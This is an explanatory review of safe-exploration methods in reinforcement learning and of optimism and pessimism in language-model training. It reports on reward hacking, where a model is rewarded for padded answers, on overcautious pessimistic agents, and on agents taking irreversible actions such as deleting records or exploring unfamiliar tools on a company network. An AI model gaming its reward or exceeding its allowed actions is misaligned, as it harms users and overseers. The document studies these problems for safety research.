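At one decision per second, 10⁴⁴ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe. The agent needs so many steps because it has to ask for help in every region of a space that grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting it with recorded data so that it needs to ask less.

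The agent also needs a perfect measure of distance. In the paper's example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat the two as nearly the same, and the agent could act alone when it should ask. A good measure would put them far apart, but its designer would have to know about the jump.

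### Whether pessimism does more harm than good

In 2003, Gaskett tested a worst-case form of Q-learning in a simulated world with a cliff and random outcomes. Cohen and Hutter summarize the finding as showing that such extreme pessimism is more harmful than helpful. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rule, which Heger introduced in 1994:

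Q̂(s, a) ← min(Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′))

The estimate can fall but never rise, so it approaches the value the action would have if every random event turned out as badly as possible. Choosing actions by this worst-case value can be reasonable. In an example from Heger, one policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310 (leaving out a small later reward that is the same for both). Choosing the second policy lowers the average by 1 but avoids a possible shortfall of 266.

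The rule works badly in the valve plant. If 60 percent of batches at A succeed, the worst possible luck is still that every batch fails. If A were the only setting, each failure would lower its score by 1 percent, and the score would fall toward 0 even though A is worth 60.

The rule is optimistic about untested actions because its estimates can only fall, so they have to start high. If A and C both start at 100, the first failed batch lowers A to 99, and a greedy controller then opens the valve to C, which is still at 100.

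Gaskett's finding is therefore evidence against assuming the worst luck, but much weaker evidence against assuming the worst about actions the agent has no data on. Cohen and Hutter's agent looks for the worst model but averages over chance outcomes within each model, so a long record at A keeps A's score near 60. Gaskett also tested a milder rule, under which the agent assumes it has a fixed probability of taking the worst action instead of the best at each future step.

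A pessimistic agent may also refuse to try anything new. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one arm's chance of a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both can change at every step in unknown ways. The worst-case agent always picks the second arm, and no run of good results from the first would change its choice. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. That justifies caution against an opponent, but a valve isn't trying to deceive the controller, and a controller that treated it as an opponent would learn nothing from years of data.

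Cohen and Hutter argue that a pessimistic agent can still be quite competent. Roughly, a 99 percent pessimistic agent can act on any pattern it is more than 99 percent sure of, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns. However, this level of pessimism (a β of 0.99) is far below the 0.99999999 needed for the guarantee in the earlier example. They have not shown that any single β would make an agent both safe and more capable than its mentor in a complex environment.

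Asking for help reduces the danger of paralysis in an emergency. If pressure builds and only the unused relief setting can save the plant, the worst-case value of Cohen and Hutter's agent falls toward 0, which makes it more likely to ask. But if the margin is drawn at random between 0 and 2, an expected advantage of 0.6 from asking gives the agent only a 30 percent chance of doing so at each step, which may be too slow.

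### Mentors who do not recognize the danger

The mentor may not know that C is dangerous. In some systems, a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions, which works only if the person recognizes them in time. Cohen and colleagues consider blocking the better solution where possible. But they believe that in many complex environments, a mentor could fail to recognize a very dangerous sequence of actions, yet never carry it out because it is so complicated and unfamiliar. Mentee and the pessimistic agent therefore ask the mentor to act, not to approve the agent's plans.

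This works better for long, peculiar sequences than for a single turn of a valve. An operator who wrongly believes that C is safe may well open it, and none of the guarantees prevents this. Under Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the mentor can still cause the event, and the agent can repeat an event that the mentor has already caused. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so a controller that wrecks the plant exactly when the operator would have has zero regret.

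A mentor can also be too cautious. If C is good but the operator never uses it, the controller may never learn that it is. Kosoy's delegative agent can eventually earn the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor, but only if the mentor always acts safely and has some chance of choosing the best action. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

When there is no mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as someone who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful with food. For the valve, a small leak at a setting between A and C could serve this purpose, but their current model does not include this kind of learning.

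## Optimism about reward within limits set for safety

An agent can also learn about a danger without reaching it, as when a small leak shows that a valve is near its limit. Several methods use such evidence to combine optimism about reward with pessimism about safety. The agent ranks its plans by the highest reward the evidence allows, but considers only plans that would be safe even in the worst case the evidence allows. Setting C could keep its optimistic score of 100, but the controller would not use it without good evidence that C was safe.

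### Keeping a way back

For Moldovan and Abbeel, exploring safely means keeping a way back. Careful skiers, they note, stay out of a valley that has no lift. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent could stop following it at a random time and still get back to its starting state with a probability of at least δ. The agent then solves a constrained problem:

maximize the expected total of rewards and exploration bonuses

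subject to: probability of being able to return to the start ≥ δ

The bonus can come from R-MAX or a similar method, so the agent is as optimistic about reward as before. The constraint only limits which policies the agent can choose.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs and averages all the environments it considers possible into one, with a penalty for every uncertain move. It finds the best way home from each state and a lower bound on the chance of getting there. Among the exploration policies that meet the stricter condition, it then picks the one with the highest total of rewards and bonuses and takes one step. The penalty can make the agent too cautious; in one test, it treated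 a move with a 20 percent chance of stranding it as if the chance were 40 percent.

The condition applies to whole policies because the danger of an action can depend on how often the agent takes it. Suppose setting G wrecks the plant once in 1,000 uses on average, and δ is 0.99. A controller that uses G ten times and then returns to A has a 99.0 percent chance of getting back safely, which just meets the condition. An eleventh use lowers the chance to 98.9 percent, which is too low. A list of permitted settings could not rule out the second policy without also ruling out the first, because both use G.

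Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works in enough of the possible environments, because a way back can exist without the agent knowing which it is. Suppose the agent knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is fatal, but not which is which. It has only an even chance of getting home, even though a way back certainly exists.

### The Mars experiment

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter many places that it could not leave. It started with a rough map made from orbit and measured the heights around it more accurately as it moved. They scored each run by how much it reduced the map's entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty.

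| Required probability of return | Entropy reduction in 15,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no constraint soon got stuck in a crater, where it had little left to discover for the rest of the run. The constrained rovers passed up some early bonuses but stayed free to collect later ones. Caution increased exploration because the terrain was full of traps. In an ergodic environment, every policy is δ-safe, so the exact condition would make no difference.

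Among the constrained rovers, those with looser limits learned more. When the required probability of not getting stranded was 1, the rover could not explore at all. The rover at 0.70 learned nearly five times as much as the one at 0.98, but its limit allowed up to a 30 percent chance of being stranded. That risk might be worth taking with one of many cheap rovers, but not with a chemical plant.

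The paper shows one run at each level, so luck may explain part of the differences. The general result has better support, because the constraint also increased the share of the map explored in many randomly generated grid worlds. Without the penalty for uncertain moves, the Mars rover did as badly when it applied the 0.98 limit to the averaged terrain as it did with no limit.

This definition of safety requires only the ability to return, so a controller that poisoned a river and then went back to A would satisfy it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can also limit the chance of leaving a set of states that the designers have declared safe, but the designers would have to know that set beforehand.

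### A safe region that grows

Other methods let the agent discover which states are safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe an algorithm called CoLSAFE-MDP that solves

maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

subject to: g(sₜ) ≥ h at every step t

Here g(s) measures how safe state s is, and h is the lowest acceptable level. The agent knows neither g nor the rewards at the start, but it gets a noisy measurement of both in every state it visits. It also knows a few states that are safe, where each action leads, and a number L, the most that g can change per unit of distance. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.)

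In the valve plant, g could be the pressure margin, which is how far the pressure is below the level that would burst the pipes. Suppose the margin must stay at or above 0 bar and changes by at most 0.5 bar for each percentage point that the valve opens. At A, which is 40 percent open, the controller's measurements put the margin at 10 bar or more. Every setting from there up to 60 percent must then be safe, because the margin would be at least 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 bar.

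The controller opens the valve to 60 percent and finds a margin of at least 6 bar, which certifies settings up to 72 percent. If the margin at 72 percent is at least 5 bar, the certified region extends to 82 percent and includes C, at 80. If the margin at 60 percent had been only 1 bar, the region would have grown by 2 points, because the steps get shorter as the plant approaches its limit.

CoLSAFE-MDP repeats the following cycle:

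1. Update the lower and upper bounds on safety around the latest measurement.
2. Certify each state that the lower bounds show to be safe, as long as the agent can reach it from the certified region and return through certified states.
3. Use the upper bounds to find uncertified states that might still be safe.
4. Look at the certified states that are one step away from such a state, and choose the one whose safety is most uncertain. If there are none, choose the most uncertain state in the whole region.
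5. Travel there through certified states and measure safety and reward.

Once the uncertainty is low enough throughout the region, the agent starts to pursue reward. It assigns each certified state the highest reward consistent with its measurements and follows the best plan that stays inside the region. If an optimistic estimate is wrong, the agent loses some reward but remains in a safe state.

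An untested state with no measurements nearby has an infinitely wide confidence interval, so it can count as safe only if it is close enough to a state already certified as safe. This is the opposite of choosing actions by an upper confidence bound, which favors untested actions because their value is uncertain.

Murali and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designers choose, the agent never falls below the safety threshold. Their guarantee about reward is looser. With the settings from their experiments and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a loss of at least 16 out of a possible 100, compared with the best policy restricted to safe states.

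They also tested the algorithm on Mars terrain, using a grid of 40 by 40 cells where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP never entered an unsafe cell, while an earlier algorithm, SNO-MDP, did so once. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, and SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds. The paper reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but a grid of that size has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure cannot be a count of different cells.

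CoLSAFE-MDP assumes that every action leads exactly where the agent expects, but a real rover can skid, and a valve set to 70 percent can overshoot to 74. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to random movements. Its agent enters a state only if the state is safe, the agent has a guaranteed way back, and it can get there without risking an unsafe state on the way. To check this, the agent has to know the probability of every place it might land.

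### Practicing on something similar

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action from a safe one that works the same way. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) compare this to a tightrope walker practicing on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. Their agent does not know in advance where its actions lead, but its designers tell it which actions are immediately harmful, which state-action pairs resemble each other, and how much the outcomes of similar pairs can differ.

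The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), switches between three policies. An optimistic policy plans the most rewarding route, and the agent follows it only if it has certified as safe every action the route might require. Otherwise, a second policy tries safe actions that resemble uncertified actions on that route or on the way back from them. Once the agent has learned enough, a third policy takes it back to the rewarding route.

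This gives the agent a reason to look for warnings, for example by running the low-pressure seal test that an optimistic planner skips. Under ASE, the controller cannot use C until it has certified that C is safe. If the designers had told the controller that the seals behave the same way in the test as at C, it could reach the higher reward by running the test.

Roderick and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent takes no dangerous action however long it runs. The proof requires a known minimum probability for every possible outcome. If that minimum is 1 percent, a possible outcome has at most about a 0.004 percent chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials. An accident that happens once in a million uses would require a far lower minimum and many more trials.

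In a grid world of islands surrounded by dangerous states, ASE never reached a dangerous state. R-MAX reached 5,016 on average, random exploration 915, and an optimistic planner based on confidence intervals 85, even though all three could use the same analogies. In a platform game where a bad jump could doom the agent several moves later, ASE again reached none, while R-MAX reached 542, random exploration 768, and the optimistic planner 83. Versions of R-MAX and random exploration restricted to certified actions were also safe, but took many more poor actions before they learned the task.

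### Learned models and a cost budget

Certifying states one at a time becomes impractical for a robot with many joints or a camera. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) certifies whole policies instead. It assigns each harmful event a cost and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay within a budget. If a wreck costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy can wreck the system once in 100 runs on average and still meet the limit, so the method's safety depends heavily on the budget.

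The agent learns a model of its environment and keeps track of every version of the model that fits the data. At first it ignores reward and explores by solving

maximize the highest total uncertainty the policy could meet in any plausible model

subject to: highest expected cost of the policy in any plausible model ≤ d

The results shrink the set of plausible models, so more policies satisfy the constraint. After a fixed number of runs, the agent maximizes reward instead of uncertainty under the same constraint. It evaluates reward in the most favorable plausible model and cost in the least favorable one.

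Yarden As and colleagues tested ActSafe on two simple balancing tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They used Gaussian processes, which predict a function's values from data and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. ActSafe incurred no safety penalties while learning. A version that ignored the uncertainty when checking safety did incur penalties, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint, but both earned somewhat more reward than ActSafe.

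The results were weaker for robots that learned from camera images using neural networks. Every agent first practiced for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behavior, because As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an untrained network safe without other knowledge. ActSafe then broke its limits much less often than earlier methods, but still broke them sometimes. For the valve, those first 200,000 steps would have to take place in a simulator or under close supervision.

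Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the unsafe practice with a cautious policy that the designers obtain beforehand from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a learning policy choose actions as long as

cost so far + highest expected cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy < d

and otherwise hands control to the cautious policy. Suppose the cautious policy keeps the valve at A, and the budget is again 0.01. If opening the valve to 60 percent and then returning to A would bring the total to 0.004, the controller may try it. If its models cannot rule out that C wrecks the plant, the total for C is close to 1, and the controller stays at A.

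Between runs, SOOPER trains the learning policy in its own model of the environment. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty also encourages it to gather data. SOOPER explores and pursues reward at the same time, whereas ActSafe explores first and so may perform badly for a long time. Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER's total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs.

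In a hardware test, SOOPER drove a fast remote-controlled race car, adjusting its steering and throttle 60 times a second to reach a goal behind three tires. The cautious policy came from a simulator that did not match the real car exactly. Across five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and always stayed within its safety limit. It also improved safely when the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

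This is good evidence that the method works on a real machine, but the car could hit a tire and still stay within the budget. How much a hit counted against the budget depended on the car's speed, so a gentle touch counted for little. Someone also returned the car to the start after each run. The valve controller would need to learn without such resets and to obey limits that apply to particular states, both of which Wendl and colleagues name as problems for future work.

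### A cliff with no warning slope

All of these methods depend on knowledge that the agent cannot safely acquire by itself.

| Method | Known to be safe at the start | Knowledge about danger | Knowledge about what actions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return constraint | Starting state | Danger means being unable to return | Probabilities for the possible environments |
| ASE | Some state-action pairs | Which actions are immediately harmful | Reliable analogies and a minimum probability |
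| CoLSAFE-MDP | Some states | Noisy measurements that change gradually | Known exactly |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | Some states | Measurements that change gradually | Known probabilities |
| ActSafe | Some policies | Cost of each event | Learned, assuming smooth behavior |
| SOOPER | One policy | Cost of each event | Learned, assuming smooth behavior |

The valve plant has a safe start because A has a long record. But a controller that starts in one safe region may be unable to reach another. If openings between 50 and 60 percent made the plant shake itself apart while C was safe, the controller could not cross that range and would never use C. It would lose up to 30 in discounted value, a small loss compared with a wreck.

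The second requirement is a safety signal that gets worse before an accident. If the controller can record only whether the plant is intact, every setting looks safe until one destroys the plant. A separate signal can help even when the reward is misleading. For example, a boiler's output may rise until it bursts, but a gauge on its wall might show the steel stretching early enough for CoLSAFE-MDP to count the extra steam as reward and still stop in time.

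Such a gauge is useful only if the danger grows gradually. Suppose the pressure margin is at least 10 bar at 40 percent, 6 at 60 and 5 at 72, as before, but the seals give way suddenly at 78 percent. The margin then falls faster than the engineers' limit of 0.5 bar per point allows, but there is no sign of this in the measurements, where the steepest fall so far is only 0.2 bar per point. CoLSAFE-MDP certifies every setting up to 82 percent as safe, and the controller opens the valve to C with a false guarantee of safety.

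Choosing a higher limit does not solve the problem, and if the margin jumped instantaneously, no finite limit would be high enough. If the margin fell from 4.5 bar to −50 within one point, the limit would have to be at least 54.5 bar per point. From A, the controller could then certify only the next 0.18 points. If the valve moved only in whole points, the controller would never leave A.

The Mars settings have the same weakness. Murali and colleagues measured safety by the tangent of the slope and assumed that it changes by at most 0.08 per unit of distance. If neighboring cells are one unit apart, then under that assumption it takes at least seven cells for flat ground to become an unsafe 29-degree slope, but at a cliff the change can happen within one cell.

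Methods based on Gaussian processes must similarly assume an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its overall complexity. A limit that is too high makes the agent overly cautious, and one that is too low can make exploration unsafe (*PACSBO*, 2024). Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive a valid limit from what they normally know about a machine. General numerical methods for estimating the norm give only lower bounds, while safety requires an upper one (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024).

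Fiedler and colleagues also found that programmers often discard the guarantee unintentionally. They examined SafeOpt, an influential early algorithm that tunes a machine's settings inside a growing safe region. As far as they knew, every earlier implementation had replaced the proven error margins with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations. In simulations, the true values fell outside these margins even in fairly easy cases. The proven margins kept the algorithm safe only when the limit on the norm was correct.

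Their own version bases safety only on limits on the rate of change and the measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes work out from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the rate of change is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection is strongest when the estimate comes from data, because data from the safe region show only the rate of change there, and the rate may be much higher just outside it.

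ActSafe and SOOPER also assume smooth behavior. Their versions for complex tasks measure uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. This measure gives no warning if all the networks wrongly extend the trend from 72 percent to 80. SOOPER's cautious policy would not help either, because returning the valve to A does not repair burst seals.

The return constraint can keep the agent off a cliff if the agent sees it in time. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover measured the ground ahead before driving onto it, and their model treated the height of each square as independent of its neighbors. For the valve, an X-ray of the seals might give a similar warning. ASE could use a small replica of the plant, where burst seals would do little harm. But small seals may hold at an opening where large ones fail, so the engineers would first have to show that the replica breaks in the same way as the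 plant.

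## Optimism and pessimism in training language models

Language models do most of their learning in settings where their mistakes can't do damage. The model answers a prompt, and a program or another model scores the answer before the next prompt. The usual training methods also draw models toward untested actions much less than Q-learning does.

### Where optimism can enter

Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe the standard setup in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually arrives only at the end. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A response the model has never written has no score, so it cannot attract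 the model the way an untried valve setting attracts a Q-learning controller.

These methods explore mainly by chance, because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. Designers can increase the randomness or add a small reward for keeping the model's choices varied. Random sampling easily finds common responses but rarely finds uncommon ones. If the model gives a response a probability of one in a million, a group of 16 samples has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of containing it.

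Yang and colleagues list a few exceptions that do learn action values for language models, including one that learns them from fixed data with conservative updates. In most training, though, optimism comes either from a bonus the designers add or from a learned reward model that scores unfamiliar text too highly.

### Novelty bonuses for text

Researchers have adapted most of the novelty bonuses from video games. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists versions based on upper confidence bounds, random network distillation (RND) and the model's internal representations. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares the internal representations of responses to the same prompt and gives a larger bonus to a response that differs from the rest in a direction few others share. The bonus has a weight of 0.1 relative to the main reward.

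Novelty is hard to define for text. Some methods treat improbable tokens as novel, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model can then raise its bonus by writing nonsense, the textual equivalent of watching a noisy TV. *Count Counts* (2025), which estimates how often the model has produced similar reasoning, found that giving a bonus to too many tokens led to "aimless exploration". It therefore withholds the bonus from some tokens, such as Python code in a math task where the model cannot run it.

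A few methods reward certainty instead. One uses the model's own confidence as its only reward, and another rewards confidence on easy problems but penalizes it on hard ones. According to Yang and colleagues, nobody has compared these methods on a shared benchmark, so it is unclear which kind of bonus works best.

### Bonuses in learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and designers train a reward model to predict their choices. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. With the usual formula, a lead of 2 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 88 percent of the time. The designers then train the language model to maximize

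expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of it saved before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far π's response probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets the size of the penalty for this change. The best policy gives each response *y* a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the response's reward.

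In online RLHF, people also compare responses from the updated model, and the cycle repeats. People can then label an unusual response, but only if the model writes it. Several teams tried to encourage unusual responses by making the reward model optimistic. They trained it both to fit the comparisons and to raise the highest achievable value of the objective above. Fitting the comparisons was supposed to hold down the scores of familiar responses while the scores of unfamiliar ones rose.

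Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that this formula does not produce optimism. The highest achievable value for a prompt is β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's responses. Training can raise Z, and with it the bonus, by adding the same number to every score, which does not make the model explore more. For example, if the scores of two responses rise from 8 and 6 to 108 and 106, the lead is still 2, so the predicted preferences and the best policy stay the same.

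Some designers replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance, which can make the bonus counterproductive. With two common alternatives, the bonus is largest when the new model matches the reference model exactly, so it pulls the new model back toward familiar responses. The earlier methods often worked anyway because their programmers used approximations that favor rare responses.

Li and colleagues proposed a replacement, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), which cancels the pull toward the reference model. In its simplest form, the bonus is minus the average of π(y) over the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01. Raising π for the first response then lowers the bonus 50 times as much as raising it equally for the second, so the bonus shifts probability toward the rare response. In practice, they apply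 the bonus only to responses that lost a comparison, to avoid suppressing good ones.

They tested GEB on two language models over three rounds of training, with a reward model in place of human raters. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting version.

| Bonus, with the KL penalty | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Earlier formula, applied literally | 78.4% | 73.1% |
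| Three earlier methods as programmed | 77.6–79.7% | 71.6–74.2% |
| Three versions of GEB | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The literal formula made no difference, as expected from the proof. GEB's gains were small, and the responses were hardly more varied. The share of distinct word pairs in Llama's responses rose from 0.270 to at most 0.274.

GEB helped more when good answers were rare. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 math problems after removing those it could solve within two attempts. On problems from a 2025 math competition, the model's chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 tries was 23 percent without the bonus and between 28 and 29 percent with it.

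GEB uses rarity under the reference model as a substitute for uncertainty. Like other novelty bonuses, it treats original and dangerous responses alike. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty more directly, by how much two candidate reward functions can disagree about a new pair of responses compared with earlier pairs. They prove that the regret of their optimistic method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, the proof assumes that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates and lies between 0 and 1, so it does not cover catastrophic losses.

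### The same uncertainty with either sign

The opposite approach is to lower the scores of uncertain responses. Designers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ, or by training one that gives a range of scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), for example, describes reward models that produce an upper and a lower confidence bound for every score.

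Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived an optimistic and a pessimistic reward from the same estimate. They start from the best policy above, which weights each response by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, they average this weight over its possible values and ask which single reward would give the same result:

optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

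Suppose r has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

optimistic reward = μ + σ²/2β

For the pessimistic version, they imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of r with a worse one but has to pay β times the KL divergence between the two. In the normal case, the adversary's best move is to lower the mean by some amount *d* without changing the spread. This costs βd²/2σ², so the adversary minimizes

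μ − d + βd²/2σ²

The minimum is at d = σ²/β. Substituting this gives

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/2β

Suppose that β is 1 and that a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model is equally likely to give. Answer A is of a familiar kind, with a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Answer B is unusual, with a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Reward used in training | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that the trained model gives B |
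|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 27% |
| Optimistic | 6.125 | 7 | 71% |
| Pessimistic | 5.875 | 3 | 5% |

The two uncertain rewards use the same data and differ only in a plus or minus sign, yet B wins under one and A under the other. When β is 4, the corrections are a quarter as large, and A wins under both.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version Bayes-optimal when robustness is not a concern, but the claim depends on treating exp(r/β) as a probability that the response is optimal. A designer who instead maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean reward.

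The pessimistic formula also explains three rules that researchers already used to combine several reward models. Taking the average score corresponds to a very large β, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a β near zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average matches the formula when the scores are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments and warn that the formula is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent and does not reflect mistakes that all five share.

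### When the reward model overrates unfamiliar text

Reward hacking occurs when a language model earns high scores without giving better answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single scoring error can distort GRPO training. In its example, a model gives four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". One response is short and useful and scores 8. Another is long, repetitive and full of bold type, but the reward model gives it 20, which raises the group's average to 9. GRPO scores each response relative to that average, so the useful response gets −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66, and training makes the padded one more likely.

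The overestimate affects training only after the model has written such a response. A wreck at setting C would correct the valve controller's estimate, but the reward model will score the padded answer highly again if the language model repeats it. The error lasts until someone collects new human judgments or changes the reward model.

Pan and colleagues reduce the influence of uncertain scores, which would bring the padded answer's effect close to zero. Their main experiments tested how well the estimated uncertainty identifies unreliable scores. On safety data, the half of predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty had a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best earlier method. They leave broader tests of the effect on language-model training to future work.

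Other methods subtract a penalty from the reward. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) sets the penalty in proportion to the reward's uncertainty during training, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty for responses with unusual features.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) builds pessimism into the reward model itself. At each step, the method generates many responses, finds those the current reward model scores highest, and lowers their scores relative to ordinary responses. It also keeps training on the human comparisons, so a response can keep its high score if the comparisons support it. Conservative Q-learning treats action values in much the same way.

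Researchers trained small language models to summarize online posts, then used another language model to compare their summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often it rated the trained models' summaries as better.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the model trained on the ordinary reward model drifted far from normal summaries and nearly always lost. The pessimistic reward model prevented this, but its best result was only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward model's with a KL penalty. Combining the pessimistic reward model with the KL penalty was worse than using either alone. The KL penalty already discourages unfamiliar responses, so adding a second form of pessimism can easily be too much.

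Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn RND's novelty bonus into a penalty. They apply the penalty in best-of-N sampling, where a trained language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. A larger N gives the language model more chances to write a good answer, but also to write a bad one that the reward model scores too highly.

Their method replaces RND's random target with the reward model's internal features and trains the predictor on typical answers. It subtracts the prediction error from the score, which lowers the scores of unusual answers. On grade-school math problems with 512 answers to choose from, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. The ordinary reward model had peaked at 79.3 percent with fewer answers, so most of the gain came from preventing the decline in accuracy as the number of answers grew.

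On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model's accuracy fell to 1.7 percent when it was used to choose among 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 11.0 percent, but picking the most familiar answer without using the reward model gave 22.1 percent, so including the reward model made the selection worse. Familiarity is still not a measure of quality, since the same rule would reject a correct answer in an unusual form.

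The choice of features mattered. When Yu and colleagues used a random target network instead, the final accuracy on the grade-school problems never exceeded 74.9 percent. They suspect that an earlier attempt to use RND as a bonus for language models had mixed results because it also did not build on features from a trained model.

### From bad text to irreversible actions

Yang and colleagues call the language-model environment "fully resettable" because a program can return to any prompt and sample again. This is true when the program only scores the text the model writes. If that text is a command that would delete a database, the mistake wastes a little computing time. If the model is an agent whose commands run on a live system, the same command may destroy the data. Engineers can restore a test system from a copy, but they cannot unsend an email or reliably recover a payment.

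The two forms of the effective reward differ most in such cases. Suppose an agent could run a cleanup command it has never used. The command has a 90 percent chance of working, for a reward of 8, and a 10 percent chance of deleting a customer's records, for a reward of −10. A familiar command is worth 6, and β is 1. The exact optimistic formula gives the new command a score of 7.9, so training on this reward would favor it. If the designers lower the reward for deleting records to −1,000, the optimistic score is still 7.9, while the mean falls from 6.2 to −92.8 and the pessimistic score falls from −7.7 to about −998.

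The simpler formula for a normal distribution is even less suitable. With the loss at −10, it gives the new command an optimistic score of 20.8, although the best possible outcome is worth only 8. A larger loss raises this score further, because it increases the variance. Anyone using the formula to score an agent's actions would first have to check the shape of the distribution.

### Whether exploration lasts after training

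Exploration bonuses normally stop when training ends, but the habits they reinforced can remain in the model's weights. A bonus that shrinks with familiarity may leave only a weak habit, since exploring earns little by the end of training. A reward for investigating each new environment does not shrink like this and seems more likely to have a lasting effect.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a reward of the second kind. They listed the places, objects and possible actions that an agent could discover in each simulated environment, and rewarded the agent for the share it found. Training alternated between this exploration and ordinary tasks. After training, the agents explored without a goal, wrote a summary of what they had learned, and used it to complete a task. They explored more widely and completed more tasks than agents trained only on tasks, which tended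 to stop early or revisit familiar places.

This is evidence that exploration rewarded in training can continue afterwards, at least when the agent has instructions to explore. The tests took place in simulated households, science experiments and crafting games, where a careless action did no real damage. The exploration reward was based on the number of discoveries and included no penalty for harm. An agent with the same habit on a company's network might try unfamiliar tools to find out what they do.

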